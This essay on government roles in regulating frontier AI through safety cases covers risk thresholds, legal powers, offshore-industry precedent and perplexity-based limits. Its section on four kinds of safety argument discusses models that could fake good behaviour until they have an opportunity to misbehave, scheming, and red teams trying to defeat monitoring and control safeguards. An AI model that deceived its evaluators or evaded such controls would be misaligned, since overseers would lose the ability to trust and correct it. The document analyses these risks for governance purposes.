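# Government roles in a safety-case regime for advanced AI: setting risk thresholds, employing experts and auditing developers' claims

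## What a safety case is and who does what

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or operates the system writes the argument, and someone else judges it. British regulators have used safety cases for decades in nuclear power, offshore oil and gas, and rail. Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and the British government have been adapting the method to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Their main concern is that people could misuse a model to cause a catastrophe, for example by developing a biological weapon, or that humans could lose control of a model with catastrophic results.

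A government that adopts safety cases has to decide how much risk the public should bear, obtain the evidence, employ people who can judge the arguments, and decide whether the developer, the company that built it, may release the model. It does not have to design safe AI itself. How hard the government's jobs are depends a lot on what the safety case contains.

### The parts of a safety case

Several writers on AI take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence, which says the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and address a particular use of the system in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also uses this definition. A safety case so defined has four parts. The claim states what counts as safe enough. The evidence is what the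 developer has observed, measured or documented, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The context is the conditions under which the case is supposed to hold.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a purely illustrative example in which a developer wants to put a new AI model online. The claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The context is that anyone with a free account can use the model, while a second AI program monitors the traffic and reports suspected misuse to staff. The developer also allows for a year of progress in prompting and in scaffolding, the software people wrap around a model to get more out of it, and commits to writing a new safety case once progress has used up that allowance.

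The argument for the claim goes roughly as follows. To cause such an event, the model would need certain dangerous abilities. Experts have listed those abilities and set a red line for each, below which the model could not do harm on that scale even if it tried. The model crosses none of them. As evidence, the developer supplies a report on how it identified the risks, the results of the expert consultation, and scores from evaluations (tests of what the model can do). It also supplies a report by outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a forecast of how far later improvements might raise the model's abilities.

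A reviewer might accept every test score and still reject the conclusion because the experts left a dangerous ability off their list. She might also distrust the scores themselves, even if she accepts the list, because the testers failed to get the model to show all it can do. Safety engineers call a specific doubt like this a defeater. A written argument lets a reviewer connect each doubt to the step it challenges, which a folder of test results does not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises some AI work for leaving out the reasoning that links evidence to claims. It cites a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between.

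None of the evidence listed in the example measures a one in ten million chance. Buhl and colleagues accept that early safety cases will probably have to use broad wording, or capability thresholds (stated levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt) as stand-ins for risk. But they insist that the claim concern an outcome. "We ran the best available tests" describes the developer's procedure, and it could be true of a very dangerous model. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

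### Goals instead of rules

The older way to regulate a hazard is to prescribe specific precautions. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, used two sets of accidents to contrast this approach with the safety case in a lecture, *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996). In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required at least two outlets for every seam, a prescriptive rule that an inspector can enforce by counting the outlets. The second set of accidents happened in the 1970s, when there was an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and a release of toxic chemicals at Seveso in Italy. The British regulations that followed in 1984 required manufacturers who handled certain dangerous substances to produce a safety case, showing that they had identified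 their major hazards and had adequate controls in place. They did not prescribe a specific precaution like the second outlet. Cullen explained that major accidents tend to arise from several things going wrong together, so the next one is unlikely to repeat the last.

In his view, specific rules tell companies what the law expects of them, make breaches easier to detect and make enforcement more consistent. But they also go out of date, cannot cover every contingency, and can weaken a company's sense that safety is its own responsibility. Under a goal-based law, the company must show that it has met the objective by whatever means it chose, and the regulator must judge whether it has succeeded, which is harder and more subjective than checking compliance with a rule.

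Buhl and colleagues think the conditions of the AI industry favour safety cases over detailed rules, at least for the highest-risk systems. Nobody yet knows which precise measures would reliably make a frontier model safe, so a detailed rulebook might lock in bad practice. Developers also know far more about their models than regulators do, and there are only a handful of developers, who can afford the cost of safety cases. Buhl and colleagues concede that a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the regulator is doing its job. Because review involves judgment, a poor case may also sometimes get through.

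Regulators can combine safety cases with fixed rules. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends turning safety cases into hard standards where possible. A regulator might reason that a model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself and survive on the internet, or if the developer has secured its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and closely monitors what it does on the company's servers. The regulator could then turn that reasoning into a fixed requirement. Feakins and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose, since safety cases exist to avoid rigid rules. The objection is a good one if a checklist replaces the safety argument, but weaker if the rules supplement it. Cullen himself thought that offshore oil would still need some detailed regulations under the general objectives.

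### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

Formal safety cases go back to the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, but the best-known regime grew out of the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum. On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module set off a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The government appointed Lord Cullen to lead a public inquiry, and he published his report on 12 November 1990. The energy secretary gave Parliament a summary of it the same day (Hansard, 1990).

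Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and Occidental had been successfully prosecuted over some of them. But Cullen thought the inspection system had not looked hard enough at how the company managed safety. The system also had very few inspectors. An opposition spokesman told the House that eight full-time field inspectors had been covering 217 installations.

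The report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The central one was that every installation's operator should submit a safety case covering its safety management system, its control of major hazards, and its arrangements for refuge, evacuation and rescue. No new installation was to start work until the regulator had accepted its case. This went beyond the 1984 rules for chemical plants, under which the regulator could demand improvements but gave no formal approval. Tony Barrell, who headed the new offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defended this requirement in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). He argued that it would be inconsistent to make a company demonstrate that it was safe and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. He also pointed to the isolation of offshore workers, who have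 few ways out when an accident escalates. Reviewing the cases required more staff, and Barrell's division grew from about 100 to 226 in its first year, with a target of 400.

The regulations came into force in 1993, and from the end of November 1995 it was unlawful to operate an installation in British waters without an accepted case. An operator that failed to follow the procedures in its own safety case could face prosecution. Cullen called the result "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

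It is hard to say whether the regime made the North Sea safer. The regulator's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) reports a substantial reduction in risk, but the figures came from calculations in a limited number of the safety cases themselves. Nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and most of the others credited the Cullen report. Managers broadly supported the idea but complained of paperwork, and the regime cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion to the end of 1995. Much later, Buhl and colleagues looked across industries and found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do, and some safety cases have failed badly. The offshore record shows that a government can build such a regime within a few years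 and that industry can operate under it, but it is weaker evidence of how many lives the regime saved.

### From oil platforms to AI models

Three pieces of work in 2024 applied the idea to frontier AI. In March, Clymer and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure that a developer could use to argue that a catastrophe is unlikely. The developer describes the whole system and the decision to be made, names the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model's weights. It then divides the system into parts, asks whether any part could cause one of those outcomes alone, and finally asks whether the parts could do so together. The last step is important because a developer can run millions of copies of a model at once.

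Buhl and colleagues were more concerned with institutions. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that specify which tests they will run and which model abilities will trigger extra safeguards. A safety case concerns one model, and to make one the developer must do more than follow its framework. It must also explain why a model that stays within the framework poses an acceptable risk, which it may not have examined when writing the framework.

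AISI began a research programme to write "sketches", partial safety cases that set out what the argument might look like for a given safety method. Its early partners included two frontier developers and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research. The institute acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024, because the necessary science did not exist. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later article from the institute by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, still lists basic problems as unsolved, including how to word the top-level claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. Practice has moved some way past sketches, though. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites a paper, available by April 2026, on lessons from an outside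 review of a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own.

In older industries, engineers start the safety case at the design stage and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the AI literature for treating it as a document for release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it did not fail in tests. The criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who deliberately concentrate on deployment, than to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a document that the developer starts during training and updates after release. A regulator that first sees the safety case just before release can approve or reject it, but can no longer influence how the developer trains the model. Nuclear regulators commonly comment on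 early drafts for this reason.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types, which most later work has adopted. They illustrate the types with a robber and a diamond. One might be confident that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant, because he is in jail, because he does not steal, or because the head of a security firm vouches for the arrangements.

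The infant corresponds to an inability argument: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A red team first works out how someone might use the model to do great harm, or how the model might do it unaided. Because testing the harmful act itself would be reckless, the team designs proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that the model could do if it were capable of the act, such as answering questions about bioweapon development. The developer then trains the model specifically on the proxy tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and shows that it still fails. The argument is weak in three places: the red team may overlook a strategy that a determined attacker would find, the training may not draw out everything the model can do, and users may later invent better scaffolding. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose a margin of safety,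 so that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task.

In a control argument, the developer concedes that the model might be dangerous without safeguards, but claims that safeguards such as monitoring or isolation prevent the harm. The developer assumes that the model and its users intend harm, and a red team tries to defeat the safeguards as they would. The argument holds only while the model's weights are secure, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the safeguards.

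A developer makes a trustworthiness argument when its model could cause a catastrophe and would get past the safeguards if it tried. The developer claims that the model will not cause one because it reliably behaves as intended, and the evidence is the model's behaviour across a wide range of tests. This evidence is limited because users together will put far more effort into tricking the model than the testers did, and rare inputs missed in testing may turn up in use. A more serious problem is that the model might be faking good behaviour until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably take fundamental research advances. One of the AISI programme's attempts at the problem is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which builds on a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot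 the flaws.

The last type of argument is deference, in which the developer relies on AI advisers that say the model is safe. The developer must first show that the advisers' judgment is at least as good as that of human experts and that they report it honestly. But showing that an adviser is honest takes a trustworthiness argument about the adviser, so deference has all the difficulties just described. A regulator that accepted a deference argument would also be handing over much of its own job.

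Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these types in order as models improved. In early 2024 they judged that current models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, but they did not expect inability arguments to last, since a model able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that control arguments weaken too. A red team's failure to break the safeguards is reassuring only if the red team is at least as cunning as the model, and that becomes hard to ensure once models rival human experts. The reviewer's job therefore gets harder as the stakes rise, because the arguments that are easiest to check stop working first.

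### Who does what

A safety case needs a writer, a reviewer and a decision-maker, though Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator sometimes both reviews the case and makes the decision. For frontier AI, four kinds of organisation share the work. The developer writes the safety case. The regulator is a public body with legal power to demand evidence, set conditions or stop a release. A government evaluator, such as AISI, tests models but need not have any such power. An auditor, from outside both the developer and the government, checks the developer's safety claims. The table shows how these organisations would divide the tasks in a fully developed regime.

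| Task | Developer | Regulator | Government evaluator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the acceptable level of risk | May hold itself to a stricter limit | Sets the limit, within the law | Advises on what tests can measure | No role |
| Write the safety case | Writes it and keeps it current | Issues guidance, comments on drafts | Researches methods and templates | May supply some of the evidence |
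| Get the evidence to reviewers | Discloses it | Compels disclosure if necessary | Receives it by agreement or by law | Receives it by contract or by law |
| Test the model | Runs the main evaluations | Can require further tests | Runs its own tests | Repeats selected tests |
| Review the argument | Reviews it internally first | Judges the whole case | Advises on technical points | Looks for defeaters |
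| Decide on release | Decides whether to seek it | Accepts, refuses or sets conditions | Reports its findings | Reports its findings |
| Watch the model in use | Monitors it and reports problems | Reopens or withdraws acceptance | Tests again after changes | Checks that the case still holds |

Much of this work could be reassigned without anyone losing a right. For example, an auditor can run a test in place of a government evaluator, and may do it better. But only a government can legitimately set the level of risk that the public must accept, compel a developer to hand over evidence, or make a release lawful or unlawful.

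Most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer, and they have not agreed to the risk. Cullen observed that society does not demand the total elimination of risk, and he regarded where to set the limit as a matter of policy for regulators and, if need be, legislators. Clymer and colleagues use a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the period of deployment as their example of a threshold, while Buhl and colleagues use one in ten million per year. For a deployment lasting a year, the two thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, though both groups are specialists with much the same worries. Technical expertise will not settle how much risk to accept, because no experiment could show which threshold is right.

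A private body can refuse to endorse a model, but only a body with legal authority can force an unwilling company to open its files or keep its product off the market. Clymer and colleagues allow that an industry committee might assess safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues describe how a company's board could base its decisions on one. Such arrangements may work well for a company's decisions about its own conduct, but they do not bind competitors that stay out, and the public cannot vote out a company's board.

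Using outside checkers does not shift these responsibilities either. Under the British rules now in force, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an independent verifier must be technically competent and may not examine anything they have been responsible for, but accepting the safety case remains the public authority's job. According to HSE's guidance on an earlier version, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, the verifier has no duties under the regulations. The installation's operator or owner must run an effective verification scheme.

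## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A regulator that accepts a safety case also accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Someone has to set a threshold for that risk in advance. Otherwise reviewers will decide case by case how much is acceptable, under pressure from a company that has already paid for the model. Governments have rarely set such thresholds for AI, and a House of Commons committee has found that they are missing.

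### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

AI policy uses three kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be, for example by requiring that an attack killing 1,000 people have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year. A capability threshold limits what a model can do without extra safeguards, such as talking a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations.

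Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat compute as a very rough proxy for risk, and capabilities as a better but still imperfect one. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts. But risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to use it for harm, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would use capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards, because evaluations can measure capabilities more reliably than anyone can estimate risks.

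The European Union uses compute in roughly this way. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then test the model and reduce the risks. An American executive order, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10²⁶. Such thresholds go out of date quickly. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, but they also cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

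A regulator can apply a risk threshold directly, by comparing it with an estimate of an AI model's risk and demanding more safeguards if the estimate is too high. Most industries that have risk thresholds use them this way. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for this, and they recommend relying mainly on an indirect method. It starts with setting the risk threshold and then building a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to the harm. The risk model is used to work out how capable an AI model could be before the risk crossed the threshold, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, which developers can test against.

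When Koessler and colleagues wrote, developers mostly chose their capability thresholds by asking whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Such a threshold may be too strict, for instance if few attackers could get access to the model. And if a developer sets one threshold for hacking and another for biology, the two may unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk. Deriving both from the same risk threshold would prevent this.

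Even on the indirect route, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A developer that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run further tests, but release would not be automatically forbidden.

### How other industries chose their numbers

Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on how to set a risk threshold, so they looked at what regulators elsewhere had done. One of the strictest thresholds comes from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers could not measure that rate directly in tests, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. They have to calculate it from the failure rates of parts and assumptions about how parts fail together.

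The British approach, which HSE set out for nuclear power stations, uses two risk thresholds. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that dates from a 1974 statute. The operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, if a plant exposes its neighbours to a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the upper threshold, and a cheap valve would halve that risk, the operator must still fit the valve.

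The test is useful for AI when nobody is sure that the upper limit is in the right place, because a developer whose model is under the limit still has to adopt any cheap safeguard that would help. Critics, however, call the test vague and say that it stifles innovation.

For its 1983 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public and compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor in generating electricity. One goal concerns the risk to individuals within a mile of a plant, and another the risk to the population within 50 miles. The commission uses the goals to judge whether plants, including those already licensed, need new general safety requirements. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a precedent for their indirect route.

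Regulators have mostly set risk thresholds by looking at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, by copying another industry's threshold, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, so the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year, recurs often.

Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office treats 1 in a billion as unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion as acceptable. The activities differ, but it is hard to think of a difference that would justify Swiss limits 100,000 times stricter.

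Some of the variation comes from how averse regulators are to large accidents. An annual 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and an annual 1 in 100 chance of 10 deaths both average 0.1 deaths per year, so a regulator that cared only about the average would treat them alike. The Dutch nuclear regulator is stricter about larger accidents, limiting the probability of one with 10 × N deaths to 10⁻⁵/N² per year. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths to 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. The worst AI scenarios involve far more than 1,000 deaths, so the choice of how quickly to lower the limit as deaths increase could matter more than the initial limit.

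Shipping regulators are among the few that have tried a systematic cost-benefit analysis. They used aviation as their reference because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's benefits from company revenues, calculated the benefit to society per expected death, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues see a problem with doing the same for AI because many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific advances, may not show up in anyone's revenue.

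A risk limit also means little until the regulator says what it covers. American rocket launches used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The industry then moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. An AI regulator must likewise choose between one limit for each kind of attack and one for all of them. It must also say whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole industry, because ten models that each add a risk of 1 in 10,000 together add about 1 in 1,000. The time period matters too, because a biological weapon may take several years to develop, and a limit on harm within 12 months of release could miss it.

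### A worked example

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a government allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that five capable attackers try each year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success without the model and a 0.3 per cent chance with its help.

The model then adds 0.2 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success. Over five attempts a year, that comes to about 1 per cent a year, which is 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, the safeguards must deny the model's help to 99 per cent of attempts. With fifty attempts a year, the figure rises to 99.9 per cent. In general, the safeguards must deny help to at least a share 1 − L/(n × u) of attempts, where L is the limit, n is the number of attempts per year and u is the increase in each attempt's chance of success. The table shows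 how the required share changes with these inputs.

| Capable attackers per year | Chance of success, without and with the model | Added chance per year | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 20 years | 0.1% and 0.3% | 0.01% | None |
| 5 | 0.1% and 0.11% | 0.05% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.1% and 0.3% | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.1% and 1.1% | 5% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 0.1% and 0.3% | 10% | 99.9% |

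The same arithmetic can be worked backwards to set a capability threshold. Tests may not be able to show that safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts, so suppose that the developer can show only 90 per cent. With five attackers, the model could then be allowed to raise the chance of success by at most 0.02 percentage points, from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. With no safeguards, it could be allowed to raise the chance only to 0.102 per cent. The capability threshold would be the level of biological skill at which a model gives that much help, and the evaluators would have to find that level.

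Nobody knows any of these inputs well. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of how many capable groups exist, but they cannot count the groups they have not detected. Attacks on this scale are so rare that the 0.1 per cent would be close to a guess. The 0.3 per cent would have to come from indirect evidence, such as experiments in which volunteers try harmless versions of the work with and without the model. Red-teamers would provide the estimate of the share of attempts that the safeguards stop, but they may be less patient than real attackers. Neither developers nor governments could fill in the table alone. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors.

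The calculation also makes two assumptions. The first is that the 99 per cent refers to whole attempts at an attack, each of which may include many requests to the model. If each request has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who makes 100 requests has a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The second is that attackers who get past the safeguards are no more dangerous than those who fail, although they probably are.

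Even without the model, the five attackers together have about a 0.5 per cent chance of success per year. The limit in the example applies only to the risk the model adds, called its marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure for harms that AI makes worse but did not create. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

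It is often unclear what baseline to use when measuring the risk a model adds. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, a developer could argue that its own model adds no risk. The rival could make the same argument in return, so each could use the other's recklessness to justify its own. A regulator can prevent this by setting the baseline itself, for instance as the level of risk with no frontier models on the market.

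### The charge of false precision

One objection to numerical risk thresholds is that they present guesses as measurements. AISI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a discussion of thresholds at the AI Action Summit in 2025 with representatives of AI developers, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that participants saw several obstacles to copying the precise probabilities used in older industries. Frontier models are new and constantly changing, they have little history of accidents, and they have so many uses that their risks are hard to estimate. Participants also warned that expressing a threshold as a probability can hide how much it depends on value judgements. Koessler and colleagues add that once a risk estimate affects whether a product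 can be sold, its maker has a reason to produce a low one, which is easy to do when the risk is so uncertain.

Some participants replied that nuclear power was still new when people started discussing risk thresholds for it. The comparison helps a little, but engineers could test a reactor's pumps and valves separately, and those parts do not look for ways around the safety system as attackers do.

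A government accepts some level of risk whenever it lets a model onto the market, whether or not anyone writes the level down. Koessler and colleagues note that companies already make this choice implicitly each time they release a model. Stating the limit separates the political question of how much risk people should have to bear from the question, for experts, of how much risk a particular model carries. In the worked example, a critic who thinks 99 per cent is excessive has to say whether she would tolerate a greater chance of mass death or thinks there are fewer attackers. Someone could then check the second claim. Setting the limit before the tests also makes it harder to adjust to suit a finished product.

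I would go no further than that for the estimates, which deserve much less trust than the limit.

An estimate should be a range, and the regulator should say in advance which end of the range has to meet the limit. If the evidence is consistent with anything from five to fifty attackers, a cautious regulator would ask for safeguards that stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, and a developer that objects can look for evidence that narrows the range. To make it harder for developers to produce artificially low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or require developers to break a scenario into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and have different people assess each stage. Sometimes the range will be so wide that the safeguards required run from none to 99.9 per cent, as in the table. The regulator cannot decide such a case with the risk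 threshold and has to use capability thresholds with a generous margin instead.

### Who should set the limit

The European Union largely leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer that signs the European Commission's code of practice agrees to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must refer to model abilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin in case, for example, tests miss some of the model's abilities or attackers get around its safeguards. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable by these criteria. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

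This is close to a safety case, but the developer sets its own acceptance criteria, so two developers could follow the code faithfully and accept very different chances of the same catastrophe. The argument for letting developers set the criteria is that they know the most about their models, and that an official limit might be badly wrong for a technology that changes so fast. Their knowledge helps them estimate the risk, but it doesn't help them decide how much of it people outside the company should bear. Because the harm would fall largely on those people, Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally define risk thresholds, and that companies should do it if regulators do not.

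Experts mostly share the distrust of developers, but they are also wary of letting governments set thresholds alone. In autumn 2024, researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 people to a survey, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were other AI researchers (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Their average answers on who should set thresholds were as follows.

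| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Support for panels is compatible with letting governments make the final decision. A panel can gather knowledge that no ministry has, but it cannot make its conclusion binding, and none of the five options covered what should happen if its members disagree. Respondents agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44). The statement with the most support in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

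Respondents were neutral on average (0.00) about whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment, mainly because they distrusted the available estimates. They were much more supportive of further scrutiny before deployment (1.49). Koessler and colleagues' central proposal, to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, got moderate support overall (0.54). Private-sector respondents were neutral on it (−0.08), while the others mostly agreed (0.70). Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that they are.

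If governments are to decide, there is a case for deciding together. Developers offer their models around the world and an attack could happen anywhere, but a government answers only to its own voters. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may need to cover harm in every country. A common limit would also weaken the argument that a cautious country merely loses the market to a careless one. The survey's respondents favoured international harmonisation (1.14).

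Governments that are competing to lead in AI will probably find it hard to agree on a limit. The British and Swiss limits described above differ by a factor of 100,000, even though the two countries are not rivals and both have long experience of industrial hazards. A single state can set a limit for models in its own market without waiting for the others, count foreign deaths in the same way as domestic ones, and offer that limit as a starting point for negotiation.

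### Perplexity as a shared limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of common limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, which developers try to reduce during pretraining, the first stage of training. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

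Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, they wrote, and society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

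This is a capability threshold that uses perplexity as a proxy for general ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but said that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a perplexity limit would have treated them the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

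Kaplan also warned that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Pachocki had already acknowledged some of the weaknesses, including that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not measure progress outside pretraining.

Any fixed limit would also need frequent revision. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year since then. A limit set 0.05 below the current level would take developers more than two years to reach at the old rate, but about four months at the new rate.

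Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity limit would be worth having, though other ways of slowing development would be better. They warn that developers could game it, but consider it less open to gaming than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it uses a concrete metric. That criticism of safety cases is fair when the developer also chooses the standard, but it has less force if a government has set the risk threshold and someone else judges the argument. Perplexity could then be used as Koessler and colleagues use compute, as an early and easily measured sign that a model needs a full safety case.

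## Legal powers to demand evidence and stop a release

A risk limit does little if a developer may withhold its evidence and release the model anyway. As of December 2026, no government has all the legal powers it would need to run a safety-case regime for frontier AI. The European Union has most of them on paper. The American federal government has gone furthest in holding models back, but with very little legal basis. Britain created the first state body for testing advanced models, but that body has no power to compel developers.

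### Seven powers

A regulator must be able to require a safety case. Without that power, the developer may release a model unless the regulator can show that it is dangerous. The regulator must also be able to send back a poor case. Offshore operators needed an accepted case to work lawfully, so they had a strong reason to fix a weak argument quickly.

The developer decides what goes into the safety case, so the regulator also needs a right to see documents that the developer left out, such as raw test results, failed experiments and objections from staff. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example of what such documents might reveal. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refused a task in a capability test, the refusal did not show whether it could do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which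 risks overstating what the model can do. Counting them as failures would have produced a safer-looking score from the same test. OpenAI disclosed its choice, at least in part, but no regulator had required it to.

Documents cover only the tests the developer chose to run. To check them, the regulator or an evaluator working for it needs access to the model itself before release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

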